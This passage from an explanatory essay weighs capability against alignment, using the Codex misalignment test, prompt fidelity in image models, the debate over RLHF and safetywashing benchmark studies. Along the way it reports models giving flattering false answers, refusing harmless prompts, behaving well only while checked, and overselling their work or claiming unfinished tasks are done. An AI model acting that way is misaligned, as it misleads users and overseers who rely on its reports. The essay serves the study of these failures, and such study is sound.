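Li and Liu argue for drawing the line by training's effect on the model instead. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss whether its examples come from human writers, a search program or a stronger model, so it can pass on abilities the model lacked. Reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for departing from the original model may only make outputs the model could already produce more common. A higher score shows that training changed what a model tends to do, but Li and Liu think anyone who says it created a capability should also explain how.

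This criterion sorts changes in ability, but it does not define alignment, because judging alignment also requires knowing what people want. For example, training a model to flatter people more reliably would be elicitation, since the model could already flatter them, but few users would want it.

### The gap between what a model can do and what it does

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, defined capability and alignment together in *What is the alignment problem?* (2022). A system is capable if it could do the intended task, and aligned if it does the task as well as it could. Every failure is then a failure of capability, of alignment or of both. Leike warns that the two are hard to separate in practice, because doing so requires proving that a system could do something it has not done. Similarly, a caller whose question goes unanswered cannot tell whether the customer service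 representative doesn't know the answer or was told not to give it.

Chen and colleagues had already proposed a test in their 2021 paper on Codex. They count a model as misaligned if it gives output B where the user would prefer A, and two conditions hold:

1. The model is capable of giving A.
2. The model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

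A model that cannot produce A is incompetent, not misaligned. A hidden ability still counts as a capability if better prompting, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or direct changes to the network can bring it out, or if the model can do another task that requires it.

To apply the test, Chen and colleagues put examples of code into the prompt before asking Codex to write a function. Some examples were correct, and others had subtle bugs common in real code, such as an off-by-one error or a single wrong character. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap.

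The results with correct examples are good evidence for the first condition, since they show that Codex could write better code. The evidence for the second condition, that Codex could tell when the user did not want bugs, is weaker. Chen and colleagues inferred this from their assumption that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code.

They also considered whether Codex did worse because the prompts were unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely to matter much, because it had trained on public code from GitHub, which contains plenty of similar bugs. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) later found that Codex made predictable errors depending on how a prompt framed the problem, and that it adjusted its answers towards anchors placed in the prompt. Buggy examples may affect it in the same way. Codex could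 write better code with some prompts but perhaps not with this one, so whether the result is a failure of ability depends on what "capable" means.

A small model that writes buggy code after every prompt is incompetent, while a larger one that writes the same buggy code only after buggy examples is misaligned. Misalignment in this sense can therefore increase with model size just because ability does, even if larger models respond to bad prompts the same way smaller ones do.

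The test also assumes that one can already make the distinction Li and Liu want to draw, because Chen and colleagues allow only techniques that bring out hidden abilities "rather than adding new capabilities". Nearly all reward training of image models uses far less data than pretraining. If all of it counted as bringing out hidden abilities for that reason, even a layout that a model had never drawn correctly would count as a case of misalignment once later training fixed it.

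### What the system is trying to do

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, described "intent alignment" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". His *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) gives the example of a system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its user wants them. Christiano calls this system aligned because it was trying to do what the user wanted. Correcting the belief would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. He prefers this narrow definition because a broader one would include many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different methods.

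Intent alignment separates motives from competence more clearly than the other criteria, but it requires evidence about motives. Chen and colleagues thought it unclear how far a model like Codex has any intent. They wrote that, given its training, one could better describe it as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help. It is hard to say even that much about a network that predicts how to remove noise from a picture.

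The Codex paper's two conditions concern a model's abilities, which researchers can test, rather than its motives. But a system that behaved well only because it expected someone to check would pass this test and still lack intent alignment, because it would show no gap between what it can do and what it does, at least while people were checking.

### Five failures under five criteria

Stage and signal are properties of training, so the table lists them for the training that would normally repair each failure. The effect column describes what that training would do. The last two columns classify the failure itself.

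| Failure | Stage | Signal | Effect | Codex test | Intent alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A layout the model never gets right | Capability if new pretraining data repairs it, alignment if later training does | Capability if a program checks the layout | Creation | Incompetent | No sign of a wrong aim |
| "No umbrella", obeyed half the time | Same as above | Capability if a program looks for umbrellas, alignment if people choose the pictures | Elicitation | Misaligned if the model can tell what "no" asks for | Unclear |
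| A correct but ugly image | Usually alignment | Alignment | Elicitation if it sometimes draws an attractive version | Misaligned if it can also tell that the user wants beauty | Unclear |
| A refused harmless prompt | Alignment | Alignment | Elicitation | Misaligned if it can tell that the prompt is harmless | Aligned if it made an honest mistake |
| A flattering false answer | Alignment | Alignment if raters judge it, capability if a program checks the facts | Elicitation if it answers a neutral question correctly | Misaligned if it can also tell that the user wants the truth | Misaligned if it aims to please instead of inform |

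The layout example shows that the stage of training is a poor guide to its effect. The reward training that taught an image model to follow position prompts was alignment training by stage, but it led the model to produce pictures that the earlier model rarely or never produced. If the right layout does turn up once in 10,000 pictures, the first condition of the Codex test may hold after all.

A model that leaves out the umbrellas only 50% of the time when asked to may be ignoring the word "no". To check, a researcher could generate many pictures for "a couple in the rain with umbrellas" and "a couple in the rain with no umbrellas". If umbrellas appear in half the pictures for both prompts, the pictures give no evidence that the model can tell the requests apart, and the failure looks like one of ability. If umbrellas appear in 95% of the first set and 50% of the second, the model responds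 to "no", but unreliably.

Even then, "misaligned" may imply more purpose than the model has. Research on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another kind of AI failure, incoherent behaviour that undermines itself and serves no consistent goal. A model that omits the umbrella with one random seed and draws it with the next fits that description better than a model with a settled preference for umbrellas.

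The user who got the ugly picture never asked for an attractive one. Leike distinguishes explicit intentions, which people put into their instructions, from implicit ones, such as not wanting a language model to make things up. The wish for an attractive picture is often implicit, but someone who needs a diagram may not care how it looks. Accuracy and beauty can also compete, so even if the model has drawn prettier pictures, it fell short only if it could have made this one prettier without making it less accurate.

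Whether a refusal is a failure of capability or alignment depends on why the model refuses. If it mistakes a question about harmless bacteria for one about weapons, it lacks ability by the Codex test because it cannot tell what kind of request it has received. Christiano would allow that it may still be trying to do the right thing. If it recognises the question as harmless and still refuses, it is misaligned with the user, though it may be following its developer's policy. A reader commenting on Leike's post similarly objected that the systems in his examples of misalignment were serving somebody other than the person complaining. Describing a model as aligned is therefore incomplete without saying whom it is aligned with.

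The flattering answer is the easiest of the five to test. A tester can ask the same factual question with and without a hint of the user's opinion. If the model answers correctly only without the hint, it has learned the fact but doesn't use it when the hint is present. Rewarding correct answers could fix this, and the fix would count as capability training if classified by its training signal, even though the model would learn no new fact.

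### Why prompt fidelity is the contested case

Manners and mathematical skill are easy to tell apart in a language model, because a model can have either without the other. Prompt fidelity in an image model is harder to classify, because drawing the requested scene takes skill and is also what the user wants. A developer who trains a model to put a dog on the correct side of a tie can truthfully call the result better capability or better alignment.

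The disagreement is mostly about whether understanding a request counts as capability or alignment. An image model can fail because it canndraw the scene, or because it could draw the scene but misunderstood the prompt, as when a model drew a horse riding an astronaut only after the prompt was reworded. Under Leike's definition, the second kind of failure looks like an alignment problem, because the model could have done the task. For Christiano it is not one, because a model can try to give someone what they want and still be mistaken about what that is.

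The result of the Codex test depends on how one measures the second condition. Judging by its pictures alone, a model that puts red on the wrong cube seems unable to tell the two requests apart. But linear classifiers could read the correct pairing of colours and objects from CLIP's text embeddings, even though CLIP matched captions to pictures badly. The colour error is misalignment if having this information is enough to meet the condition, but incompetence if the model must also use it when drawing.

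Researchers can avoid some of this confusion by reporting separately how often a model succeeds with the original prompt, with a better-worded prompt and with many attempts. They could then see which fix is likely to help, whether they call the failure one of capability or of alignment.

### Is preference training alignment work?

An argument about RLHF involves the same ambiguity. RLHF makes models do more of what people ask for, which is alignment by most definitions, and it also makes them easier to sell.

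Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends his work on RLHF as a first step. He argues that the simplest plausible way to align a system is to have people judge its actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expected problems because people cannot easily judge the consequences of complicated actions, and a system might behave well until it was too late to correct. But he thought researchers could study those problems better once they had a working basic version. Later proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need many of the same parts.

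One objection to RLHF is that it speeds up dangerous progress by making AI more useful. Christiano thought its commercial effect at the time was small, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. He also thought others would soon have developed it anyway, and guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training away their visible signs. He answered that researchers can still train models without it, and that RLHF helps them produce realistic examples of models misleading their overseers.

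Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He saw RLHF as the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced capabilities research as much as an investment of about $10 billion would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano answered that comparisons between an OpenAI model with supervised tuning and its successor with RLHF showed only modest differences. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good conversations would have had much the same effect.

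That reply is a reasonable defence of reinforcement learning as an algorithm, but a weaker one of training models to suit their users, because supervised training on good conversations does that too. Habryka's figure is a personal estimate, and neither of them could observe what would have happened without RLHF.

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that much alignment work, however well meant, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, published in The Gradient, points out that many people who worry about existential risk strongly criticise the approaches of OpenAI and Anthropic.

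Christiano did not treat every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure. For example, he singled out work on models that seem to "know" what people want but do something else. Chen and colleagues tried to measure a similar gap.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes current models that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks and where a program cannot easily check the result. Some of it may be inability, since the tasks are hard. But a model that finds its own omission when asked to review the work could have reported it the first time. Preference training is poorly suited to correcting this fault, because raters who miss the omission will reward the confident report.

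Ngo (2024) argues in *Defining alignment research* that alignment and capability are primarily properties of AI systems, and that using the terms to classify research causes confusion. This may explain why the argument is so hard to settle. One training run can change both properties, so calling it "alignment work" does not show how much it changed each.

### Do safety benchmarks measure something other than capability?

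In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured whether more capable models automatically score better on safety tests. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They chose measurement because they considered verbal arguments unreliable on both sides of the dispute. One argument they collected is that preference training amounts to "business alignment", because the preferences mostly concern commercial tasks such as summarising text and completing code.

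They took 26 chat models and 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. After putting all the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between the models:

capabilities score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12).

The capabilities score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the models' capability test results. For each safety benchmark, the researchers then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capabilities scores and their safety results, where higher results meant safer models. A correlation of 100% would mean that both measures ranked the models in the same order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

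| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' choices between two models | 62.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safety training | −31.4% |
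| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

By this measure, the two preference benchmarks look much like ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to general capability. But more capable models did worse on flattery, so a developer could not expect scaling alone to stop a model from giving flattering false answers.

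How closely calibration appears to track accuracy can depend on the formula used to measure it. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model is 90% sure of every answer and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

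These correlations compare different models, so they do not show how preference training changes any one of them. Preference scores can rise with capability across models and still improve greatly with alignment training, as when people preferred the small InstructGPT model to GPT-3. But Ren and colleagues found that some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench, so a high score is poor evidence that a model has had much alignment training. They recommend that creators of new safety benchmarks report how scores correlate with capability, and that developers claim progress on safety only when it exceeds what greater capability alone would bring.

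*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time earned 0.690 on the benchmark's main score, higher than five of the 21 models that did distinguish between the records. The link between R-Judge results and capability depended on the measure used. Across 20 models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with accuracy on safe records alone. The second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, which suggests that correlations from small groups of models are unreliable.

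They also found that models which avoided harmful tasks on one benchmark, AgentHarm, tended to resist jailbreaks on another test. The correlation was 0.72 across 19 models after they adjusted for knowledge. The uncertainty is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the correlation suggests that the two tests measure something in common besides knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so this is not evidence of safety in general.

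*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong et al., 2026) compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often correlated as strongly as scores on tests of the same capability. Scores on safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly. In these data, capability therefore behaves much like one general quality, while "safety" covers several that need not improve together. Some benchmarks also seem to be mislabeled. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases.

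Comparing versions of the same model avoids many of these difficulties. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes giving a model different personality traits and measuring which benchmark scores change. If a safety score changes while MMLU stays the same, the safety benchmark probably measures more than competence. Researchers could also compare a model's scores before and after preference training in this way.
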